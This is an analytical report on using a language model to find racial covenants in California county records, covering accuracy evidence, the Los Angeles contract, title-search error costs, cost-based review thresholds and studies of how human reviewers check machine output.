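Yolo may have useful evidence that it has not published. About two-thirds of its documents date from 1985 or later, when clauses forbidding discrimination were common. The model had made mistakes on those clauses in Santa Clara, where RegLab's run stopped at 1980. If the model also processed Yolo's newer records and wrongly flagged one document in 1,000, staff would have received about 1,500 false flags, more than the number of documents the county modified. Staff would have noticed, and a short note on what they saw would help every county that still has to search its modern records.

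### Does the model need retraining elsewhere?

In RegLab's *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani and colleagues name San Francisco, Yolo and the University of Nevada's Racist Covenants Research Project in Reno as partners and describe the work as ongoing. They write that the system "performs robustly" across jurisdictions and document formats and reaches high performance without further fine-tuning. They do not report how many pages the model processed in San Francisco or Reno, or how many covenants it found there.

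| Place | Recall reported | Precision reported |
|---|---|---|
| The 739 test pages | 99.4% | 100% |
| Santa Clara County, full run | None | 99%, from 200 flags |
| Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Yolo County | None from RegLab or in the county's slides | None from RegLab or in the county's slides |
| San Francisco | None from RegLab | None from RegLab |
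| Reno | None from RegLab | None from RegLab |

The claim may well be true. Deeds are formulaic, the training pages came from several states, and the team has seen output from the new counties that outsiders have not seen. The team also has little obvious reason to hide a failure, since a county can retrain the model if necessary.

People who start using the model in a new county see the records it flags but not the ones it misses. Unless someone searched for missed records in Yolo, San Francisco or Reno, the claim of "high performance" is evidence of precision at most.

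The claim also covers only fine-tuning. The team chose its confidence threshold and its "fair housing" filter to suit Santa Clara's pages, so another county might need different settings even if it used the same model unchanged.

Each partner chose to work with a university, so the partners are not a random sample of counties. Yolo's recorder had also pushed for the state law. Such offices probably have more committed staff than average, and perhaps better records. The Reno partners are researchers rather than a recorder's office. Nevada leaves it to owners to disavow a covenant, so the Reno work is unlikely to test the review by counsel that California requires.

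Each partner could run a fair test with little work by checking the model against covenants that people had found without it, as with Santa Clara's manual pilot. If the model flags all 100 covenants in a sample, its recall on similar covenants is very likely above 97%. Three such results, published separately, would be better evidence about new counties than the single combined score from the 739 pages.

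### The Los Angeles contract

Los Angeles County has about 447 million pages, more than five times as many as Santa Clara. The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Request Approval of Contract #23-019 with Extract Systems* (2023) sets out a five-year contract that the county can extend to seven and a half years, for $7.84 million plus a 10% reserve. Extract Systems converts the pages to text and searches them for a list of words. Staff then confirm, change or reject each match, and county counsel does the same before the software blacks out the whole sentence.

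The county's sample list has 24 search terms, including "Caucasian" and "Negro" but also "Blood", "Master" and "Servant". All of them concern race, religion or ancestry, although the contract's definition of unlawful covenants also covers age, disability and family status. "Mexican" is not on the list, so the search would miss a clause that named only Mexicans unless the county has since added the word, as the contract allows.

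Some of the terms will also produce many false matches. If the software matches letters inside longer words, as Santa Clara's word search did, it will flag every "terrace" as a match for "race". If one page in 200 contained a listed term, staff would have to review about 2.2 million pages, which would take more than 12,000 hours at 20 seconds per page. A clerk tired from reviewing so many pages may start rejecting real covenants, so low precision can also reduce the program's recall.

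The contract has firmer terms on volume than on accuracy. The company must process at least 50 million pages a year, and the county may deduct $50 per occurrence if the company falls short, the same amount as for missing a monthly meeting. The county also holds back 15% of the setup payments, about $25,000 in all, until the software passes acceptance testing and goes live. The statement of work sets no minimum recall or precision, but it requires a test plan with agreed conditions for passing, and the county could have put an accuracy target there.

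At the contract's minimum pace, the search would cover 375 million pages in seven and a half years, the same number of pages that the contract price covers. About 72 million pages would remain unread. The county planned to start with its most recent documents and work backwards to 1850, so the unread pages would be the oldest ones, and they make up more than half of everything from before 1977. About 312 million pages date from 1977 to 2021, so at the minimum pace the search would not reach 1976 until about 2030.

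The price seems to be based on this shortfall. The company charges an average of 1.69 cents a page: 3.125 cents for pages up to 1976, which also need an index, and 1.4 cents for later ones. That average is right only if about 63 million of the 375 million pages are from 1976 or earlier, but the county has about 135 million of those. It can buy the remaining pages at the same rate for about $1.2 million, but the reserve is only $784,000. The company may work faster than the minimum, and the county may have changed the order of the search. If the order hasn't changed, most of the racial covenants will be searched last, and a low count in the first years would reflect that order more than the number of covenants in Los Angeles.

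Two other provisions could improve quality. The software has to report how many matches staff and counsel approved, changed or denied, so the county can calculate precision at each stage at any time. It also has to keep all the text it extracts, so the county can search for new terms later. The county could also run a second search of that text with a language model. At Santa Clara's cost of $356 for 7.2 million pages, searching all 447 million pages would cost about $22,000 in computing. The second search would be subject to the same OCR errors as the first, but it could find covenants that contain none of the listed words.

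Los Angeles County's program page links to a "data story" about the program's progress. The most useful figure to look for would be the number of pages searched from each decade, because a total for all years could consist almost entirely of recent mortgages and liens.

### What a search costs

RegLab's $356 covers only the computing needed to run its model on images that already exist. The Los Angeles contract also makes the county responsible for supplying images of the older records from books and microfilm. If Yolo had spent its entire $1 million on scanning and preserving 810,000 records, each would have cost about $1.23. At that price, the 38.7 million documents that Los Angeles listed for conversion would cost about $48 million. The true cost is probably much lower, because large jobs cost less per document, but scanning could easily cost more than the search.

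Salinas told the Davis Vanguard that hiring a vendor for the search would have been "very expensive", but did not give a price. At Los Angeles County's average of 3.5 pages per document, Yolo has about 8 million pages. At the Los Angeles contract's rate of 1.4 cents per page, searching them would have cost roughly $113,000, though a small county would probably have to pay more per page. The free model may therefore have saved Yolo roughly a tenth of the project's total cost. For a county whose records are still on film, the whole project would still be expensive even with a free model.

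Cost has also shaped the law in other states. According to *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, a draft bill in Washington would have had cities and counties review their own recorded covenants, but legislators replaced this with a process for owners because of objections about staff time. Connecticut dropped a plan for an archive of redacted covenants after the State Librarian testified about the expense. Surani and colleagues argue that a cheap search could change such decisions. The search would help with the reading, but people would still have to scan the records, check the flags and prepare the redactions.

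### Searches by volunteers and advocates

Outside California, people other than recorders have done much of the searching. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, Justice InDeed, a group of legal and social justice advocates, runs a digital archive where owners can look up their property. The county has more than 7,000 racial covenants (Longoria, 2026, *7,000 racist land covenants in Washtenaw County can be repealed*). Owners who find one can have it amended or repealed through the county's Register of Deeds.

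Washtenaw's figure of 7,000 is about six times Yolo's 1,172 if it counts documents, but lower than Yolo's 8,187 if it counts properties. Longoria does not specify which it counts, or how the group did its search.

Mapping Prejudice, the Minnesota project that Pyo and Jiao describe, has volunteers read pages picked out by a word search. Recorder's staff do the same job in Los Angeles. The volunteers can remove false matches, but they cannot raise recall above that of the word search because they do not see the covenants it missed. If several volunteers read the same page, their disagreements give an estimate of reading errors.

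History projects also have a different purpose. A map of segregation can be accurate enough for historians with 5% of the covenants missing, as long as the missing ones are not concentrated in one neighborhood, but a recorder has to redact every covenant. A search method that works well for a history project may therefore not be good enough for a county.

### What changes from one county to the next

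The model's accuracy in a new county can depend on scan quality. Yolo digitized its older records during the project, partly to make them more legible, so the model may well have missed fewer covenants there than in Santa Clara's old scans.

Handwriting probably reduces recall. A county whose clerks changed to typewriters later than Santa Clara's would have more unreadable pages from the years when covenants were spreading. Orange County Clerk-Recorder (2022) and Sacramento County Clerk/Recorder leave handwritten documents to staff, but under the Los Angeles contract, pages from the 1850s onward go through OCR, which is defined to include handwriting. A handwritten page can count toward the 50 million a year even if the software garbles it.

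The wording of covenants varies with time and place. Santa Clara is the only California county that the article names as a source of training pages, so the model may not have been trained on the forms that developers used in San Francisco or Los Angeles. A language model should handle unfamiliar wording better than a fixed word list, but nobody has published a measurement of how much better.

Unlawful clauses can also appear in unexpected types of document. San Jose's Oak Hill Cemetery, which the city owned until 1933, sold at least 50 burial plots for "the human dead of the Caucasian race". A county that searched only house deeds would miss them. Los Angeles plans to search every type of document, including maps. This should find more covenants, but the software will also process more clean pages, which it could flag by mistake.

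Some counties cannot easily retrieve their own record images. Surani and colleagues found some that could access their digitized records only through a private vendor's cloud system. Even Santa Clara County, whose partnership began in October 2022, did not extract its full collection until February 2024.

Access is even harder for outsiders because California recorders charge for copies. Surani and colleagues estimate that buying the 7.2 million Santa Clara pages would have cost over $20 million, at $4 for the first page of a document and $2 for each further page. Even an audit of 48,000 pages could cost $192,000 if each page came from a different document. In practice, only the county or a partner with a data agreement can measure how many covenants a search missed.

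Finally, staff and equipment differ between counties. RegLab believes any information technology professional can run its packaged software, which it tested on a single consumer graphics card and on four data-center processors. For weaker machines, it suggests compressing the model, which somewhat reduces speed and performance. The 99.4% score is for the uncompressed model, so a county that compresses it should check that the new version still flags covenants the county already knows about.

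In Santa Clara, the Stanford team evaluated the model and the county reorganized its work around the results. A county that downloads the software without a partner has to do both, and may not have the staff. Santa Clara expected its $2 fee to pay for up to three positions, before the cost of lawyers, scanning or software. Counties with fewer filings will collect less.

### Few covenants or a poor search

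For any county,

documents found = documents searched × prevalence × recall

A county knows how many documents it searched and how many covenants it found, but not how many covenants its records contain, so it cannot calculate recall from these totals. If all of Yolo's covenants were in its 810,000 historical records and staff and counsel made no mistakes, each row of this table would fit what the county reported.

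| Documents with a covenant | Recall | Documents found | Covenants per 1,000 historical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,184 | 99% | 1,172 | 1.5 |
| 1,465 | 80% | 1,172 | 1.8 |
| 2,344 | 50% | 1,172 | 2.9 |

Comparing Yolo with Santa Clara could make Yolo's search look nearly perfect or only half complete, depending on how one counts Santa Clara's documents. Santa Clara's search found about 8,600 deeds. If they came from all 6 million of the county's documents from before 1980, the rate is 1.4 per 1,000, close to the first row. But if the 7.2 million pages are only about 2.9 million deeds, as the article's average of 2.5 pages per deed implies, the rate is 3.0 per 1,000, close to the last row.

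Even if both counties counted covenants the same way, there would be no reason to expect the same prevalence. Covenants came with subdivisions, and Yolo is still largely farmland. A ranking by total could therefore place a county that searched poorly but had many covenants above one that accurately reported only a few.

Yolo could compare its list of 58 subdivisions with a list of all those laid out between about 1910 and 1950. Staff could then read the recorded restrictions and one or two deeds from each subdivision where the search found nothing. Developers usually repeated their wording, so a few pages would often show whether the search had missed a whole neighborhood. If there were 100 subdivisions in all, checking the other 42 would take a day or two. This would catch the misses that affect the most homes, though not scattered ones in single deeds.

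### The statewide position in October 2026

The recorders' association had to submit two progress reports to the Legislature, the second by January 1, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California 2021-2022 Regular Session*. That deadline fell about a year after Los Angeles sought approval for its contract and 14 months before Yolo presented its results, so even a complete report would now be out of date.

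More recent news confirms only that the work is unfinished. In October 2026, Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported in *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents*, for the Los Angeles news site LAist, that California counties "aren't done removing" the racist language. Among the larger counties, Santa Clara had attorney approval for about 60% of its list at the time, and Los Angeles has a contract that can run until about mid-2031.

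A researcher could already compare how often each county's counsel refuses a redaction by requesting the log that Sacramento County promises to provide and asking Yolo and Los Angeles counties for the same figures.

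## What an error costs in title search and redaction

If a county's search misses a racial covenant, a home buyer may have to read an offensive clause that no court will enforce. Missing a tax lien in a title company's search is more serious because the buyer or an insurer may have to pay someone else's debt. Software can help with both searches, but a system accurate enough for covenants may be far too unreliable for liens. The consequences of errors also affect the probability threshold the software should use to flag a page. At plausible prices, staff should read any page with more than about a 5% chance of containing a covenant, far below the 75% threshold used in Santa Clara.

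### How a title search works

A title search establishes who owns a property and who else has rights in it. The searcher usually looks up the current owner in the recorder's index and follows the chain of title back sale by sale. The search ends at the "root of title", which *Title Search and Examination* (Grady, 2026) describes as the foundational recorded document for the owner's interest.

The searcher then looks for anything that each owner in the chain granted or owed, such as mortgages, building restrictions, unpaid taxes and easements (rights to use someone else's land, like a shared driveway). The index only helps locate documents, so someone still has to read them. The American Land Title Association (ALTA, 2026) surveyed 449 title professionals and reported that more than 80% of home purchases require a review of at least 11 documents, and about 21% involve more than 50.

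Before the sale, the title company clears some of the problems it finds, for example by having the seller's mortgage paid off. It lists others as exceptions, which the insurance policy does not cover. The policy covers losses from other defects, including recording mistakes and errors in the search, according to a primer by the actuarial firm Milliman (2019). A loan policy protects only the lender, so a buyer needs a separate owner's policy for coverage.

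A title policy's list of exceptions largely determines who pays for a mistake. If the search finds a driveway easement, the buyer learns about it before the sale and can offer less for the house. If the search misses it, the title company does not list it as an exception, and the insurer will usually have to cover the buyer's loss. A buyer without an owner's policy may have to bear the loss alone.

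### A missed racial covenant

A title search can go back many decades, so the title company may find a racial clause that the county missed in a 1940 deed. The buyer then receives the clause with the closing papers. The company can help the buyer request a redaction, so the county's error is not necessarily permanent.

The clause is void, so it takes no rights away from the buyer and gives a title insurer no obvious loss to pay for. It is still insulting, people may worry that it might matter, and getting it redacted takes time. It can also cause financial losses, for instance if a seller acts on it or a sale is delayed, but these should be rare.

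A county still needs a figure to weigh missed covenants against staff time. A price of $200 per home might cover a few hours of the owner's time and a small allowance for the insult, but this is a guess, and a county could reasonably choose a much higher number. It should multiply the price by the number of homes affected, because one covenant can cover many. The Southgate covenant in Palo Alto covered 196 homes, so missing it would cost $39,200 at $200 per home.

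### Lawful text under the black box

Wrong redactions may be more expensive because the hidden words may still have legal force. Suppose a deed has a racial clause next to a driveway easement, and the redaction covers both. A buyer who sees only the modification document might build a fence across the driveway. If the neighbor sued, the buyer could have to remove the fence and pay a lawyer.

The recorder has to keep the unredacted original, so a title searcher who opens it will find the easement. The searcher also has a reason to look, because the black box shows where text is missing.

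But keeping the original helps only if someone reads it. A searcher in a hurry may assume that county counsel checked the redaction and that all the hidden text was unlawful. Title software that extracts restrictions only from the newest version of a document would always miss that text.

The original may also fail to settle a dispute, because under state law only the restrictions in the modification document are in effect. An easement might survive that rule more easily than a setback requirement, because it gives someone a right to use land and doesn't just restrict the owner.

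Milliman's *Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance Industry* (2024) reports an average cost of about $26,000 per title claim, excluding fraud and forgery but including investigation and legal defense. This is a rough guide to what such a dispute could cost. If one wrong redaction in 20 led to a dispute of that size, the average cost would be $1,300 per wrong redaction. Keeping the original should make disputes less frequent, but it would do less to reduce the cost of each one. The county is immune from liability for these mistakes, so the owners or their insurers would pay.

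### A redaction filed under the wrong property

If a clerk enters the wrong name or map reference for a modification document, the error affects two properties. Anyone who looks up the house with the covenant finds only the unredacted deed, just as if the county had missed the covenant. A search for the other house returns an unrelated document, and a title examiner has to work out why it is there.

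The lawful rules on the first property are safe because the original deed remains under its correct entry. The error therefore costs about as much as a missed covenant plus an hour or two of an examiner's time, perhaps $300 for a single home.

The county is unlikely to notice this mistake, since its records show the covenant as redacted. An audit of unflagged pages would not find it either. But the modification is a copy of the original, so both should have the same names and legal description. Staff could compare the two index entries in about a minute, and software could probably do most of the comparing.

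Title companies often search a title plant, which Commercial Observer's *AI-Searched Public Records Alone Insufficient for Title Decision-Making* defines as an index of the recorded events that affect a property, arranged by its legal description. If a company copied a wrong entry from the county's index into its plant, the error could remain there after the county corrected its own index. Milliman lists errors in taking information from public records and posting it to a plant among the reasons for title claims.

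### A missed lien or easement

Unlike a racial covenant, a lien or easement can be enforceable even if the title search misses it. A lien, which is a claim on a property for an unpaid debt, generally stays with the property after a sale, so the new owner may have to pay the previous owner's tax bill to keep the house.

The most frequent claims in Milliman's data involve mortgages, judgments and liens other than those filed by unpaid builders. They cost about $26,000 each, including $5,000 for legal defense. *Claims*, a look back at title claims in 2025, mentions missed easements, missed use restrictions that were still valid, and old mortgages without a proper release.

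Legal costs alone can burden an uninsured owner. Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025) found that, in claims from refinancings, insurers spent an average of about $11,000 on investigation and defense even when the claim did not involve fraud, forgery or a person's competence to sign. ALTA commissioned both Milliman studies, and its members sell title insurance, so they have an interest in showing how expensive title problems can be. Milliman did not audit the insurers' data.

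A state regulator's figures also suggest that search errors are expensive. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Texas Title Insurance Industry Experience Report Compilation* (2025) has a separate category for mistakes in title plants, searches and abstracts (summaries of the recorded documents). The table shows combined losses and claim expenses for claims made in each year.

| Year | Search-related claims | All claims | Search-related cost | Share of total cost |
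|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 437 | 5,737 | $5.8 million | 11% |
| 2023 | 344 | 6,713 | $10.8 million | 14% |
| 2024 | 433 | 6,982 | $14.9 million | 17% |

In 2024, search-related claims cost about $34,000 each, while all other claims averaged about $11,000. The comparison is approximate because a year's costs include changes to older claims. Of the 700 claims insurers denied that year, only 9 were search-related. That fits the purpose of the insurance, which is supposed to cover mistakes in the search.

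These claims do not give an error rate for title searches, because a missed lien leads to a claim only if somebody discovers it and asks the insurer to pay. Claims also take years to arrive. Milliman estimates that insurers receive reports of half their eventual losses within about four years and 95% within 15. A company that switched to AI searches in 2026 might not know about most of its losses from those searches until after 2030.

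Better search software also could not prevent every claim. About 29% of the costs in Milliman's 2024 study came from fraud, forgery and closing procedures, which a search of public records would not reveal.

### DataTrace's test of AI title search

The most direct published evidence on AI title search comes from DataTrace, which sells access to title plants and so has a strong commercial interest in the result. *AI Alone is Not Enough for Reliable Title Search Automation* (2026) compares AI that used only public records with searches supported by DataTrace's own plant data.

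The study covered 200 residential files, which Commercial Observer describes as randomly selected. The AI could not search 16 files, and it missed at least one meaningful matter in 75 of the other 184 (40.8%). The 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 48%, so the small sample alone does not explain the high rate. The failure rate was above 36% for involuntary liens, which creditors or tax authorities place on a property without the owner's consent.

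However, the AI had only public records, while the other searches used the plant data. A person limited to public records might have missed many of the same liens. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the data, DataTrace would need to test people and AI with each source.

The plant-supported searches also served as the standard, so a lien that both searches missed would not count as an error for either. DataTrace's announcement does not name the AI product, so another company could not easily repeat the test.

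The same performance can also produce a much higher failure rate per file than per document. If each file had 11 relevant documents and the AI missed each one independently 4.7% of the time, it would miss something in about 41% of files. The AI could therefore have read most documents correctly and still failed often as a title searcher. Those failures are still serious, because one missed lien can be enough to cause a loss.

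DataTrace's financial estimate is much less convincing. The company extrapolates the misses to a year of existing-home sales and gets $148 billion in "probable" liability and a maximum of $489 billion. Title insurers paid $596 million in claims in 2022, according to Milliman, so the lower estimate is about 250 times that.

If there are about 4 million sales a year, $148 billion works out to roughly $90,000 for every sale with a miss. That is more than three times the average non-fraud claim, and many misses would probably never lead to a claim, for instance because the seller paid the debt anyway. Annette Cotton, DataTrace's chief data officer, told Commercial Observer that the study was "a projection of potential risk".

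ALTA's *AI Misses Key Title Matters in 40.8% of Files, DataTrace Study Finds* (2026) repeats the headline result but does not independently confirm it. Neither of the two nearest research papers measures how often an AI search misses a recorded lien. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Information Extraction from Real Estate Transactions* (2024), Zhao and Gao trained a model to extract data from synthetic sales contracts. In *REAL* (2025), Zhu and Han, who work for the property company Beike, tested models on 5,316 items about housing transactions and services.

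DataTrace's result is still a good reason to be cautious about AI searches of public records, but it is weak evidence that AI itself is the main problem or that buying plant data would solve it.

### A threshold based on cost

A county can use the prices of a false flag and a miss to decide which pages staff should read. Suppose a page has probability p of containing a covenant. A needless review costs C_false, and a missed covenant costs C_miss. Flagging the page has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

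p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless review costs $10 and a missed covenant costs $200, a page is worth reviewing when its chance of containing a covenant is above 10/210, or about 5%. Of 100 pages that each have a 5% chance, about five would contain a covenant. Reviewing all 100 would waste about $950 on the other 95, while skipping them all would cost about $1,000 in misses.

The formula gives a 75% threshold only if a false flag costs three times as much as a miss (C_false = 3 × C_miss). If a needless review costs $10, a missed covenant would have to cost only $3.33, which seems far too low even though the covenant is void.

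The RegLab team chose 0.75 to remove false flags on fair housing clauses, so the threshold doesn't mean the team believed a miss did so little harm. The cost rule works only with calibrated scores. If the true chance of a covenant was under 5% for most pages that scored between 0.5 and 0.75, leaving them out was consistent with the rule.

A county could find out by reading a sample of pages in that range. If 14 of 200 pages (7%) contained a covenant, the needless reviews would cost $1,860 and the covenants found would save $2,800, so the county should read the rest of the range. If only six pages contained one, the needless reviews would cost $1,940 and the covenants found would save $1,200, so the higher threshold would make sense.

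The right threshold also depends on what happens after the software makes its prediction. The table uses the $1,300 estimate for a wrong redaction and the assumption that one missed lien in 20 leads to a $26,000 claim.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff read a page that affects one home | $10 | $200 | 4.8% |
| Have staff read a document that affects 196 homes | $10 | $39,200 | 0.03% |
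| Black out a clause with no human review | $1,300 | $200 | 87% |
| Show a possible lien to a title examiner | $10 | $1,300 | 0.8% |

California requires counsel to approve redactions. The third row shows why a county should not use one threshold for everything. A score of 75% is more than enough to have a person look at a page, but too low to black out text automatically. For subdivision documents, which can affect dozens of homes, staff should read almost anything suspicious.

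By the same rule, more reading can become hard to justify on cost alone. If Santa Clara's search had 95% recall, about 450 covenants would remain. Reading all 7.2 million pages to find them would cost $1.9 million, or about $4,200 per covenant found. A county that puts the cost of each missed covenant at $200 would stop much earlier, although the statute does not exempt covenants that are expensive to find.

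### Social Security numbers

California recorders also redact Social Security numbers, and missing even one can expose someone to identity theft. The California Legislature's *AB 1168* (2007) required every recorder to set up a program to create a public version of each official record. The Legislature's *Social Security Number Truncation Program* (2010) defines truncation as redacting the first five digits and gives the public version the same legal force as the official record.

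The California Legislature's *Government Code section 27301* applies the program to documents recorded since 1980 and lets recorders include older ones. If the program's fee does not raise enough money, a recorder only has to process the share of records that the fee can pay for. The Legislature's *Civil Code Section 1798.89* (2017) generally prohibits people from submitting public documents that show more than the last four digits of a Social Security number.

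California's *Government Code section 27302* also protects the recorder from liability for mistakes in this program, but only if the recorder uses "due diligence" to find and truncate the numbers. Using an automated program "with a high rate of accuracy" counts as due diligence. The covenant law protects counties without requiring due diligence.

Section 27302 does not define "high rate of accuracy," and the phrase could be misleading. If one page in 100 contained a Social Security number, a program that truncated nothing would be right about 99% of pages. Recall, the share of Social Security numbers that the program finds and truncates, would be a much better measure.

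The section also lets anyone report the exact location of a number left exposed, and it requires the recorder to truncate that number within 10 business days. The corrected version replaces the old public record. By comparison, county counsel can take up to three months to decide on an owner's request to redact a covenant.

Fast correction matters more for Social Security numbers than for covenants because someone may copy a number while it is visible and use it to open a bank account in another person's name. Replacing the public record does not remove the copy. A covenant that stays visible for another month also does some harm, but it does not create a risk of identity theft.

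A false redaction is usually less serious in this program. If the software mistakes part of a loan number for a Social Security number, the official record still contains the missing digits. If an exposed number cost its owner $2,000 on average and a needless truncation cost $10, the software should truncate anything with more than about a 0.5% chance of being a Social Security number. The invented costs above gave a threshold of 87% for automatic redaction of covenants.

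The two programs also fail on different pages. A language model can often recognize a covenant despite several misspelled words, but a program that looks for nine digits may miss a Social Security number if OCR turns a single digit into a letter. If OCR has an independent 1% chance of misreading each digit, about 9% of Social Security numbers will contain at least one error. A good test result on covenants would therefore not show that the same OCR was accurate enough to protect personal data.

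### Using a covenant model for title work

RegLab trained its model to recognize covenants, and the 99.4% recall in the published test applies only to that task. The test does not justify using the same model to look for liens and easements once a county has made its records searchable.

The same recall might also be too low for a title search. If a file contained 11 relevant documents and the model found each one independently 99.4% of the time, it would miss at least one in about 6% of files. For complicated files with 50 relevant documents, that would rise to about 26%.

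A title search also requires connecting documents. To determine whether a 1998 mortgage still affects a property, the searcher has to look for a later release, and the absence of one may be the important finding. The RegLab model reads one page at a time, so even perfect recall on single pages would not show that it could connect documents in this way.

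## Experiments on people who check machine output

County counsel probably catches most wrong flags, but nobody has published the rate. In experiments, people who check a machine's output often accept wrong suggestions, and they overlook more errors when errors are rare. Law students who checked a language model's work on court files did better and caught most of its mistakes. If 1% of Santa Clara's 8,600 flagged deeds were flagged wrongly and counsel catches 70% of the errors, the county will record about 26 wrong redactions. The 70% is an assumption, but a county could measure its own rate with a few hours of a lawyer's time.

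### What reaches counsel's desk

*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* describes a workflow in which recorder's staff highlight the unlawful words on a copy of the deed and send it to counsel through DocuSign. Counsel approves the redaction, asks for corrections or rejects the request.

Staff black out the text after counsel approves, so the approval covers the highlighting and not the finished redaction. If a clerk draws the black box one line too low, the only remaining check is the recorder's verification. Kings County plans to send counsel the redacted document itself, which would avoid this problem.

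A lawyer can notice a false flag or a lawful clause inside the highlighting by reading the highlighted words carefully, but has to read the rest of the document to find a second covenant that nobody highlighted.

For every deed in the queue, the model and the clerk have both already recommended redaction. The experiments help show how much those recommendations might sway a lawyer.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

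Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The clearest measurement comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* as part of a review of AI in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

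*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

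County counsel resembles the second group. It's also much easier to see that a clause forbids discrimination than to rate a shadow on a mammogram. But the Santa Clara model is right about 99 times in 100, which gives a lawyer far more reason to trust it than 10 correct suggestions gave the radiologists.

Officials can also stop following a tool's recommendations over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later returned to their old habits. A check of counsel's work during the first month may therefore be a poor guide to their work in the second year.

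### Law students and default judgments

The experiment closest to counsel's task comes from debt collection. If a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited a random sample of 92 requests. Six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had refused none of the 92 on the audited requirements. Since it caught none of the six, the court probably catches less than 40% of such defective requests.

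The team then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to 10 minutes to review each case. One group worked unaided, while the other saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the court file. The students with the model were right 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took 26% less time. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

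How many defects the students caught depended heavily on the kind of defect:

| Defect | Caught without the model | Caught with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Should have ended the case | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Amounts that did not match | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Debtor's address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Ownership of the debt | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

These numbers are small, but the catch rates ranged from 50% to 94%, so 70% is a reasonable assumption for counsel. The students also rejected 9% of the cases that had no case-ending defect, even with the model's help. At that rate, counsel in Santa Clara would send back about 770 correct redactions.

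The students had better conditions than most county lawyers would. They worked for one evening from an explicit checklist, on files in which defects were fairly common. The court staff who had four minutes per case are a warning about what can happen under a heavy workload, though they worked without the model.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, viewers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

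Professionals at work also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

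Researchers explain the effect with two quantities. If H is the share of targets that a person finds and F is the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Expertise made no significant difference. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the team could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible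 comparisons.

In counsel's queue, the rare target is the wrong flag. Suppose a lawyer with no leaning either way would catch 93% of wrong flags and mistakenly refuse 7% of correct ones. If the same lawyer became reluctant to refuse, with the same sensitivity, and caught only 70%, mistaken refusals would fall to about 0.8%. With 86 wrong flags among 8,600, the results would be:

| Counsel's leaning | Errors caught | Wrong redactions recorded | Correct redactions refused |
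|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 6 | About 600 |
| Reluctant to refuse | 60 | 26 | About 65 |

The reluctant lawyer isn't necessarily careless, because refusing less often spares the staff more than 500 needless reviews. But at the prices used earlier, $1,300 for a wrong redaction and $10 for a needless review, the reluctant lawyer's errors would cost about $34,000, compared with about $14,000 for the lawyer with no leaning. This comparison holds only if someone rechecks the refusals. Refusals should be rechecked because, if the 600 correct redactions that were refused were dropped, about 600 covenants would stay in the records, at a cost of $120,000 at $200 each.

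### Is 70% realistic?

The estimate of 26 wrong redactions depends on the 1% error rate as well as the 70% catch rate. The check of 200 flags is consistent with about 25 to 310 errors on the list, so at the same catch rate the county would record about 8 to 93 wrong redactions.

The recorder's staff will probably catch some errors before counsel sees them. If staff and counsel each independently caught 70% of the wrong redactions, only about eight would get through. Their checks are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing clause can mislead both, and a lawyer who knows that a clerk has checked the page may read it less carefully. The remaining errors would also make up only about 0.3% of counsel's queue, which should make them easier to overlook.

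Counsel has several advantages over people in the laboratory studies. A person searching a cluttered image may never look at the target, whereas counsel sees a short highlighted passage and answers one legal question about it. Counsel also doesn't usually learn after each page whether the decision was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every item, probably because the feedback repeatedly showed people how rare the targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even widened their idea of a rare category, which for counsel would mean refusing more borderline clauses.

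Other differences from the experiments put counsel at a disadvantage. Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of items, and the shift grew as the rate fell further below the usual 50%. Counsel's queue also lasts months instead of an hour.

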